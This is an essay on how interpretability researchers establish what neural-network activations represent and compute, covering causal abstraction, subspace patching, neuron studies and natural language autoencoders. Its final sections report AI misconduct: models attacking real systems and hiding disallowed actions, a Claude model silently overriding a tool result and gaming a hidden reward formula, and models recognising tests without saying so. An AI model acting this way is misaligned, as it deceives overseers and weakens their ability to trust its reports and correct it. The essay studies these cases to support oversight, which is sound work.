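They also found illusory directions for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, and proved that for such a patch there is an edit to the MLP's weights that has the same effect. This could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing had found little.

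In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that even the third unit in the simple network, which obviously carries the signal from input to output, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. By their calculation, the output then rises only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5.

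That result depends on a choice of scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues don't rescale it. If we restore its length to 1, the third unit passes, with an output of 5. But the illusory direction then also gives 5, because the network has only one output and the two directions have the same connected part. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one. So in this network, the test can't tell the genuine direction from the illusory one with either calculation. The second unit does distinguish them, because it stays at 0 on every real input.

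Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the experiments. The MLP patch reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't reverse the answer. In the experiments on facts, each direction came from a single pair of facts and wasn't tested on others. Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could make a model return one particular answer.

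The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than about what to call the result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reversed the model's choice in about 70% of cases using the running total and 4% using the MLP. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, then co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version adds that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

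Later work has tried to avoid or detect the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sorts departures from a network's normal activations into those that are harmless and those that switch on hidden pathways. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activations into parts that share as little information as possible, instead of searching for the largest effect. In the simple network, the first and third units always have the same value, so this approach should keep them together. Swapping both gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5, with the dormant unit still at 0.

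*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares learned patches with patches of the whole activation. It notes that patching even the direction Makelov and colleagues trusted had a larger effect than patching the whole running total (140.7% against 123.6%). The network may not normally produce some of that effect. The difference could also arise because the whole activation contains information that works against the direction. Still, such a result is a good reason to make the comparison routinely, and to be suspicious of a learned patch's effect when patching the whole activation does nothing.

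### Being wrong about something absent

If an activation marks "waltzes" as a verb when it is a noun, the activation represents a verb that isn't there. Such errors are a problem for any account that defines content by correlation alone. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue written for interpretability researchers, gives the example of someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The state that normally occurs with horses also occurs with cows in the dark. If its content is whatever it correlates with, it means "horse, or cow at night", and the account can't count this case as a mistake.

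In the same way, BERT's activation might correlate with verbs and with nouns that could have been verbs. On a purely correlational account, its content would be "verb, or noun that looks like one", which is true of "waltzes" even when it is a noun. A more accurate probe wouldn't help, because it would only measure the correlation more precisely.

The dialogue also mentions Santa Claus, who can't correlate with anything because he doesn't exist. One reader replied that beliefs about Santa carry information about something real, the stories people tell about him. That is a reasonable answer for a language model, which learns from such stories, but it doesn't explain how the activation for "waltzes" could be mistaken.

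The dialogue's own suggestion, like Dretske's theory, makes content depend on function. An activation could represent horses because training shaped it to respond to them, even if it sometimes responds to cows. Researchers would have to study the network's training as well as the finished network to find out what the activation represents.

Another reader preferred to ask what the observer expects to see by torchlight. An observer who confidently expects a horse is wrong, but one who thinks brown fur and black-and-white spots equally likely may have a state that means "horse, or cow at night".

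Harding's correction test is closer to this second reader's proposal. In her account, a representation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. If the later layers treat "waltzes" as a second verb with the same subject, and changing the activation to "noun" stops this, then "verb" describes the activation's role better than "verb, or noun that looks like one".

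The test still needs a standard for what counts as an improvement, and Harding takes that standard from the task. BERT's label for the sentence is wrong according to the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability. But BERT first learned to predict hidden words, and treating "waltzes" as a possible verb might sometimes help with that task. The same activation could therefore be a mistake for one task but not the other.

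## Does causal structure settle what a network computes and represents?

Harding's tests deal with one property at a time. With a theory called causal abstraction, a researcher can test all the steps of a hypothesized procedure together. The researcher writes the procedure as a simple algorithm and checks whether interventions on the algorithm and the network have corresponding effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory in full, likens studying a modern network to studying the weather or an economy, where huge numbers of small variables interact. The paper recommends the theory as a protection against "just-so" stories, which sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happens inside the model.

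Geiger, Harding and colleagues illustrate the idea with a task from psychology. Someone sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the shapes match and the faces match, or if the shapes differ and the faces differ, and no otherwise. Humans and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

### A three-gate algorithm and a network

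The obvious algorithm uses three copies of one logic gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A₁ and A₂ stand for the shapes and A₃ and A₄ for the faces, each with a value of 0 or 1. One gate compares A₁ with A₂ and outputs B₁, another compares A₃ with A₄ and outputs B₂, and the last compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer, C.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a small network that implements this algorithm. Its first hidden layer has four units:

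h₁ = max(0, A₁ − A₂), h₂ = max(0, A₂ − A₁)

h₃ = max(0, A₃ − A₄), h₄ = max(0, A₄ − A₃)

If the shapes match, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If the shapes differ, one of these units is 1. So the sum p = h₁ + h₂ is 0 for matching shapes and 1 for different ones, and q = h₃ + h₄ does the same for the faces. The second hidden layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The network then multiplies these four numbers by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds up the results, and replaces a negative total with 0:

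y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

An output of 0 means yes, and anything higher means no. Some copies of the paper print the last two weights as +0.99, but then the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the network would wrongly answer no. With inputs of 0 and 1, any weight above −1 and no higher than 0 works. A weight close to −1 helps when the inputs can take other values. If the shapes differ by 1 and the faces by 3, a weight of 0 gives an output of 2, which is wrong, while −0.99 gives 0. With −0.99, the network fails only if one difference is more than 199 times the other.

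To compare the network with the algorithm, we let h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 if h₁ = h₂. In the same way, h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm. We can now copy the value of B₁ from one run of the algorithm into another and do the same with h₁ and h₂ in the network.

| Run | A₁ to A₄ | B₁, B₂ | C | h₁ to h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
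| Original | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 (no) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| Source of the patch | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 (no) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.01 (no) |
| Patched | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 (yes) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 (yes) |

Both unpatched runs output no, so the patch can't have worked by copying an answer. The algorithm predicts yes for the patched run because both pairs now count as different, and the network does output yes. Every other patch of this kind also gives the output the algorithm predicts, because the later layers use only p and q and produce the right output for all four combinations of their values.

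Geiger and colleagues express the general requirement as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. If we intervene on the network, run it and translate its final state, we should get the same result as if we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. To locate the variables, we also need to assign a separate group of units to each one, as in the example.

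### Content from a role

Geiger and colleagues propose that a match of this kind can give internal states their content. They assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, so A₃ and A₄ represent the two expressions and C represents a yes or a no. B₂ then represents whether the faces have the same expression because of its place between the inputs and the output. The network's h₃ and h₄ inherit this content because they play the same role.

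On this proposal, the units can also misrepresent, as Harding's criteria require. If both faces are smiling and someone sets h₃ to 1, the network will treat the faces as different. It will then give the wrong answer, as long as it handles the shapes correctly.

The proposal depends heavily on its assumption about inputs and outputs. Suppose we connect the same network to a sensor that detects the direction of arrows instead of the expressions on faces. Nothing inside the network has changed, but h₃ and h₄ now represent whether two arrows point the same way. The causal structure explains why they represent sameness, but not what they represent as the same. So the proposal doesn't settle cases like Egan's Visua, where the dispute is over what the inputs represent. It is more useful for BERT, since nobody disputes that its inputs are words.

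### Why trained networks need new coordinates

The units in the example correspond to the algorithm's variables because Geiger and colleagues designed them to. In a trained network, each piece of information is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron usually carries several pieces. When researchers trained a network on the same-or-different task, they couldn't find groups of neurons that corresponded to B₁ and B₂. They found the algorithm only after rotating the activations into new coordinates.

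To see why a rotation helps, suppose two properties, s and t, are each 1 or −1, and two neurons have activations 0.8s + 0.6t and −0.6s + 0.8t. If both properties are 1, the activations are 1.4 and 0.2. If both are −1, the activations are −1.4 and −0.2. Now start from the first case and patch only the first neuron, replacing its 1.4 with the −1.4 from the second case. The activations become −1.4 and 0.2. Solving for the properties gives s = −1.24 and t = −0.68, so the patch has changed both. In rotated coordinates, we can change s to −1 and leave t at 1, which gives activations of −0.2 and 1.4.

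Geiger and colleagues build this step into a principle they call "no computation without abstraction", after Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". Under this principle, a system implements an algorithm only if we can redescribe its states in new coordinates without losing information, and then group those coordinates so that they match the algorithm under interventions. The new coordinates don't have to be a rotation of the old ones, so the principle allows some strange matches.

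Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that solves the same task differently. It compares the two shapes and stores the result as D₁, but nothing uses D₁. It also computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step and stores it as D₂, which the output copies. No part of the circuit stores whether the faces match. But D₁ and D₂ are equal exactly when the faces match, so we can define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂". The circuit then matches the three-gate algorithm perfectly.

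The interventions make this match look strained. To set B₁ to 1, we have to set D₁ to 1 and replace the part that computes D₂ with a gate that compares only the faces. This rewires the circuit, whereas a patch only changes a value. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny that this circuit really uses the three-gate algorithm, but their principle doesn't rule out that it does.

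### Matching a network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed how far this problem goes. They call the change of coordinates an alignment map. They proved that if researchers may use any alignment map, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, as long as five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts, because each one is a finite string of characters.
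- No two inputs produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers patches that use values from actual runs, including already patched runs. For the same-or-different task, it implies that one network could implement both the three-gate algorithm and an algorithm that copies the first shape and then works out the answer in a single step.

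The proof depends almost entirely on how the map is built. There are far more real numbers than inputs on the list, so a map can give every input its own value on every new coordinate. Any one coordinate is then enough to identify the input and look up the value of any variable. A patch mixes coordinates from different inputs, which creates combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. Whoever builds the map can match each of these combinations to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

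Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition of computing, almost any physical system performs almost any computation. Suppose a rock passes through three physical states in three seconds, while a program goes from state X to state Y and back to X. If we count the rock's first and third states as X and its second as Y, then on such a definition the rock has run the program. David Chalmers and others replied that the parts of a program have to correspond to parts of the system, and that the system must also behave as the program specifies in situations that didn't arise.

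Sutter and colleagues' matches meet both of these demands, which is why Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's. But the theorem is narrower in scope. It applies only to networks that already solve the task, so it wouldn't show that a rock can perform the task.

Sutter and colleagues also measured in experiments how often a patched network gave the answer that an algorithm predicted. On the same-or-different task, rotations gave a much worse match with the three-gate algorithm in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early. With flexible, non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. With these maps, even a network with random weights gave the predicted answer over 80% of the time.

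They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. The two smallest models never learned this task, but flexible maps could still match them to the algorithm. Flexible maps also matched models of every size to the algorithm perfectly when the models had random weights.

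These models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't explain the results. Most likely, the map learned to do the task itself, just as Hewitt and Liang's larger probes could memorise labels that had nothing to do with grammar. But even with the flexible maps, the match with the algorithm that copies the first shape stayed around 50%, though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps weren't powerful enough.

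Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as useful because it provides a recipe for controlling a network through concepts that people understand, such as "same shape". Woodward requires a causal explanation to provide this kind of control. Geiger and colleagues are even inclined to accept their principle as a sufficient condition for implementing an algorithm, although they acknowledge that the interventions may be too complicated to carry out. This condition seems too weak. Someone with a flexible enough map could control an untrained language model, but it would be odd to explain what that model does by an algorithm supplied by the map.

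### Restricting the map

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This restriction blocks the proof, because a rotation can't give each input an arbitrary value. It also excludes the strange translation of the circuit with D₁ and D₂, since "D₁ equals D₂" isn't a linear function. One reason to expect linear maps to work is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the activations below, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction.

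But some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, store a symbol's identity in the direction of the activations and its position in their size. When the same symbol occurs twice, both positions are stored along the same line, so no rotation can separate them. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable had a non-linear form. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because most searches assumed linear maps.

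Sutter and colleagues found some support for the linear assumption when they followed one Pythia model through training. Flexible maps matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while the success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues take this as a reason to favour linear maps but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

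*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can be misleading too. It gives conditions under which these maps link causally unrelated features to imitate a variable in the algorithm. In one example, a map that combined a rotation with a more general linear function made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less prone to this problem but failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. The paper still recommends trying flexible maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the pathway they find is spurious.

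Another remedy is to settle what the network's states represent before choosing an algorithm, and then reject any match that gives a state the wrong content. On Dretske's theory, for example, a network with random weights represents nothing, so it can't be comparing shapes. This remedy works well for untrained networks but helps less in choosing between two algorithms for a trained one. We would need a theory of content to determine whether a pattern's function is to carry the comparison of the shapes or the identity of the first shape, and the activations may carry information about both. Geiger and colleagues also can't easily use this remedy, because on their account a state gets its content from the algorithm, so using the content to choose the algorithm would be circular.

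### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues prefer to ask whether the match helps us predict what the system will do next. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by the three-gate algorithm. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. A child who failed would have at best a representation of sameness that works for faces, rather than a general one. So the test helps us judge what the child represents as well as which algorithm the child uses.

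Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this approach. When they trained flexible maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names, the match was poor. The maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the problem.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. In one of their five tasks, the model had to say whether an item's price fell between two limits. For each task, they took a simple algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search, with linear maps and only ordinary prompts, to find the algorithm's variables in the model. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as by replacing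 the dollar sign with the Turkish lira sign.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, takes the value of a variable from a new prompt and patches it into several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model has probably computed the variable properly for the new prompt, and the method predicts a correct answer. To score each method, Huang and colleagues used the chance that it would rank a correct answer above a wrong one, so that guessing scores 0.5. These are the scores for the price task:

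| Method | Ordinary prompts | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| The model's confidence in its first tokens | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe did best on familiar prompts, but it lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less. It was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes that Huang and colleagues tried, and it improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. When they translated the names in sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi into another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997 and the model's confidence scored 0.767.

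The details of the method matter, though. A version that compared the first few tokens of the output instead of the answer itself scored only 0.624 on the changed currency. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is about whether a model follows an instruction to act as if it has forgotten certain facts. When they lengthened the prompts in this task, the model's confidence in its answer scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.931 against 0.860).

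Huang and colleagues also found that patching some early layers had the effects the algorithm predicted, even though the values in those layers were poor predictors of whether the model would answer correctly. The model probably computed these values properly even when its final answer was wrong. They suggest that when two representations respond equally well to patching, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts whether the answer is correct.

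This gives us a reason to choose between causal matches, but it doesn't prove that the chosen algorithm is the only one. Huang and colleagues didn't test whether a rival algorithm for the same task would have predicted as well. How much an algorithm needs to predict also depends on what we want from it. Someone who only needs to control the model on familiar prompts could accept a match that fails on the lira.

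### One neuron, two Johns

The strictest restriction on the map is to use none and study the network's own neurons. Many researchers gave this up because single neurons often respond to inputs that seem unrelated, but several studies in 2026 argued that this was premature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons give as sparse a breakdown of its computation as the directions found by sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them.

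Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its groups of neurons, called experts, for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, replied that this figure came from a single model, and repeated the measurement on 23. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model versus 37.9% in the smallest). But the largest Gemma 3 needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions may not be any easier.

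Even if neurons are the right parts to study, we still have to decide what they represent. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the model's prediction both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

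The neuron seems to represent an odd mixture of password tools and Gospels if we go by what activates it, but it represents only the name "John" if we go by its effect on the output. In the same-or-different network, the two approaches agreed because h₃ and h₄ responded to whether the faces matched, and the later layers used them for that same comparison. For this neuron the approaches disagree, so we have to choose one or find a way to combine them.

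The structure of the model favours the second approach. A neuron in an MLP always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers to the running total, and its activation can change only the size or sign of that multiple. Later layers can't use the neuron's output alone to tell the tool from the evangelist, so on Heemskerk's rule the difference isn't part of the neuron's content. An account based on what the neuron correlates with would give it a content like "password tool or Gospel author", which resembles "horse, or cow at night".

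The neuron's effects on the output don't settle what it represents either, because they are the same under two interpretations. We could take the neuron to represent that the next word is "John", in which case it would be wrong if it fired in response to a question about who wrote the second Gospel. Or we could say that it only makes "John" more likely, as an instruction might, and an instruction can't be false.

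Shone and Dunlap checked how common such mixtures are by looking at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence that many neurons look less mixed when we consider their effects. What activates a neuron still matters, because adding "John" in the wrong contexts would be a fault in the model that we couldn't detect from the neuron's output alone.

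Tigges and colleagues combine the two approaches. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, and group its activations by the job they do. They found that most neurons have either a single job or one that matters far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons from this analysis, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or a random one. But Tigges and colleagues admit that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what we count as a single concept. For example, "things called John" might be one concept or two, and tracing more connections wouldn't settle which.

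In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by both their causes and their effects, and used them to detect harmful text and to steer models. Detection depends on what causes a neuron to fire, while steering depends on its effects. The "John" neuron would be a poor detector of discussions of password cracking because it also fires for the Gospel, but it might still be a good way to make the model write "John".

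## When is reading content enough, and when is intervention needed?

The evidence we need about part of a network depends on what we want to do with it, as the "John" neuron illustrates. Some disagreements among people who write about explaining AI come from their different aims.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Roughly, such an explanation is about the network itself, describes structure that is really there, shows how that structure produces the output, and could be proved wrong by an experiment. It also has to match the network step by step. A calculator might work out 6 × 4 by adding 6 four times or by looking up the answer in a table. Both explanations predict 24, but only one matches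 the calculator's intermediate states. Content is still part of this account, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the steps to be computations over representations and use Harding's criteria for what counts as a representation.

In 2025, David Chalmers proposed "propositional interpretability", which aims to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the user is a child or wanting a test to pass. In principle, we could know all of a system's attitudes without knowing which layer holds any of them.

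Williams and colleagues argue that theories of content should guide experiments. If content depends on a state's relation to inputs, researchers need different evidence than if it depends on the behaviour the state produces. Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts, since the most useful division may depend on whether we want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular problems directly.

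Having a practical aim doesn't make weak evidence any stronger. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates three kinds of claim, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests unless someone gets round its training with a "jailbreak":

| Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go with refusal? | A probe can decode refusal from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
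| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
| What change would have made the model refuse one prompt that jailbroke it? | This change would have worked on that prompt | The change would work on other prompts |

### Detecting a condition

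A company that wants to flag conversations about making weapons needs a signal that reliably accompanies them, but the network doesn't have to use that signal. A falling barometer is likewise a useful warning of a storm, even though it doesn't cause one.

A detector for dangerous conversations should be judged by how often its alarms are right on the kind of conversations it will be used on. If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 conversations include 100 dangerous ones. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be right. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to a second check, but not if it leads to someone's account being closed.

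A detector doesn't always need its own training. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen for their causes and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A detector fails when the correlation it relies on changes, as happened to a probe when Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with the lira sign. Developers could also break the correlation themselves by training the model until the detector stops flagging it. The model might then have stopped discussing weapons, or it might only have stopped producing the signal the detector picks up.

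### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Predictions about unfamiliar inputs are more likely to hold if they rest on something the output depends on. Patching can help with prediction because it tests for this dependence, but it doesn't guarantee success. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that ablating a circuit can suppress a behaviour on the test set even though the circuit is brittle on other inputs.

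Researchers can't separate two properties that always change together in their data. Suppose every cheerful text in a dataset is about films and every gloomy one is about politics. A direction that seems to control sentiment may control topic instead. More texts of the same kind won't help researchers tell which it is, but a cheerful text about politics would. The paper compares this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and we can tell them apart only with a magnet.

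When the goal is prediction, the best evidence is success on inputs chosen because the likely explanations predict different results for them. A probe that succeeds on these inputs is a better guide than a patching result tested only on the original prompts.

### Repairing a fault

To show that a repair works, researchers have to make the change and check that it removes the fault and preserves other abilities. They don't necessarily need to know what the altered state represented. Hase and colleagues, for example, successfully edited facts in layers where causal tracing had found little evidence that the facts were stored.

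But a fault can remain in a network after it stops being visible. Shone and Dunlap studied "unlearning" methods, which are supposed to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A model that still contains the knowledge could score as low on a test as one that has lost it. The difference matters if anyone can download the model and retrain it, because hidden knowledge may be easy to recover.

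If a probe can still extract facts from a network after unlearning, and the probe didn't learn them from its own training data, the unlearning method hasn't removed them. Decoding can show this even though it doesn't show whether the network uses the facts.

### Giving the reason for an action

Suppose a model deletes a file, and an investigator says it did so because it represented the file as a duplicate. This claim is about both content and cause, so the investigator needs evidence that the model had this representation and that it would have kept the file if it had represented it as the only copy.

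To show that the model deleted the file because of what it represented about it, the investigator has to change that representation while leaving the model's other information alone. Reading the content is not enough, because the model might have deleted the file anyway. Stopping the deletion is not enough either, because the intervention might have made the model unable to delete anything. It is hard to change everything the model represents about this file without changing anything else.

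The claim is also about a single occasion, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Unlike historians or detectives, though, investigators of a network can rerun the same prompt with an altered activation and see what happens. It is harder to know whether the alteration changed the belief about the file or something else.

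These questions have become more pressing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's language model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigating such incidents often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

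### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which starts as three copies of a language model. The first stays fixed and supplies activations from one of its layers. The second, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens. The third, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone.

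The score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

At first the verbaliser wrote nonsense, because it had never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model must be "thinking about" at each point. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbaliser to write descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, while continuing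 to train the reconstructor on the new descriptions. The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

This score doesn't measure whether a description is true. The verbaliser and reconstructor could even develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so there is little sign of a code.

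A false statement in plain English can also help the reconstructor. One description wrongly said that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Naming a source on the right subject may still lead the reconstructor to nearly the same activation as an accurate description would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from descriptions damaged the reconstruction most, and that deleting false statements related to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. A description therefore scores higher for being on the right subject as well as for being accurate.

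The verbaliser is also a language model, so it can add plausible details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, if an activation encodes that someone is asking about poisons, the description might include a likely motive. A score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so a description could also omit something important that has little effect on the activation's numbers.

The rate of false statements about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved. Researchers can catch these errors by reading the text, but they can't check a statement that the model suspects it is being tested in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and they trust statements more when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, because such statements were more often true of the text. They acknowledge testing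 this only for statements about the text, so it may not hold for statements about what the model is thinking.

Even an accurate description of an activation shows only that it carries some information. We would still need an intervention to show that the model used that information.

### How the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 checked its readings

Anthropic used these descriptions to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is good support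 for their hypothesis, because the search could easily have found nothing. In Dretske's terms, the examples would be a structuring cause of the behaviour. Retraining the model without them would test this directly.

In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much internal features contribute to an output. The graph showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own.

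The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. The timing of the mentions is weaker evidence than the attribution graph, because a description can omit something the activation contains.

The researchers also tested a description by intervening. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference between the two results to the model's activation at that token. This made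 the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did.

The reward edit is better evidence than a similar experiment with a rhyme, in which the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description. The model often ended its couplet with "mouse" or "house", but the edit might simply have made those words more likely. The reward edit didn't mention odd numbers, so its effect is harder to explain that way. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

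The audit also looked for signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers obtained descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. The model was counted as aware in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 it never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% for a standard set of coding problems, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations whose users had allowed Anthropic to train on them.

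Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. The measure was lower on most real conversations than on evaluations. When they made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, it fell or stayed the same for all of them. It also rose when they added to the activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted it. This last check is less convincing on its own, because adding such a direction might make the descriptions mention tests regardless of what the model believed.

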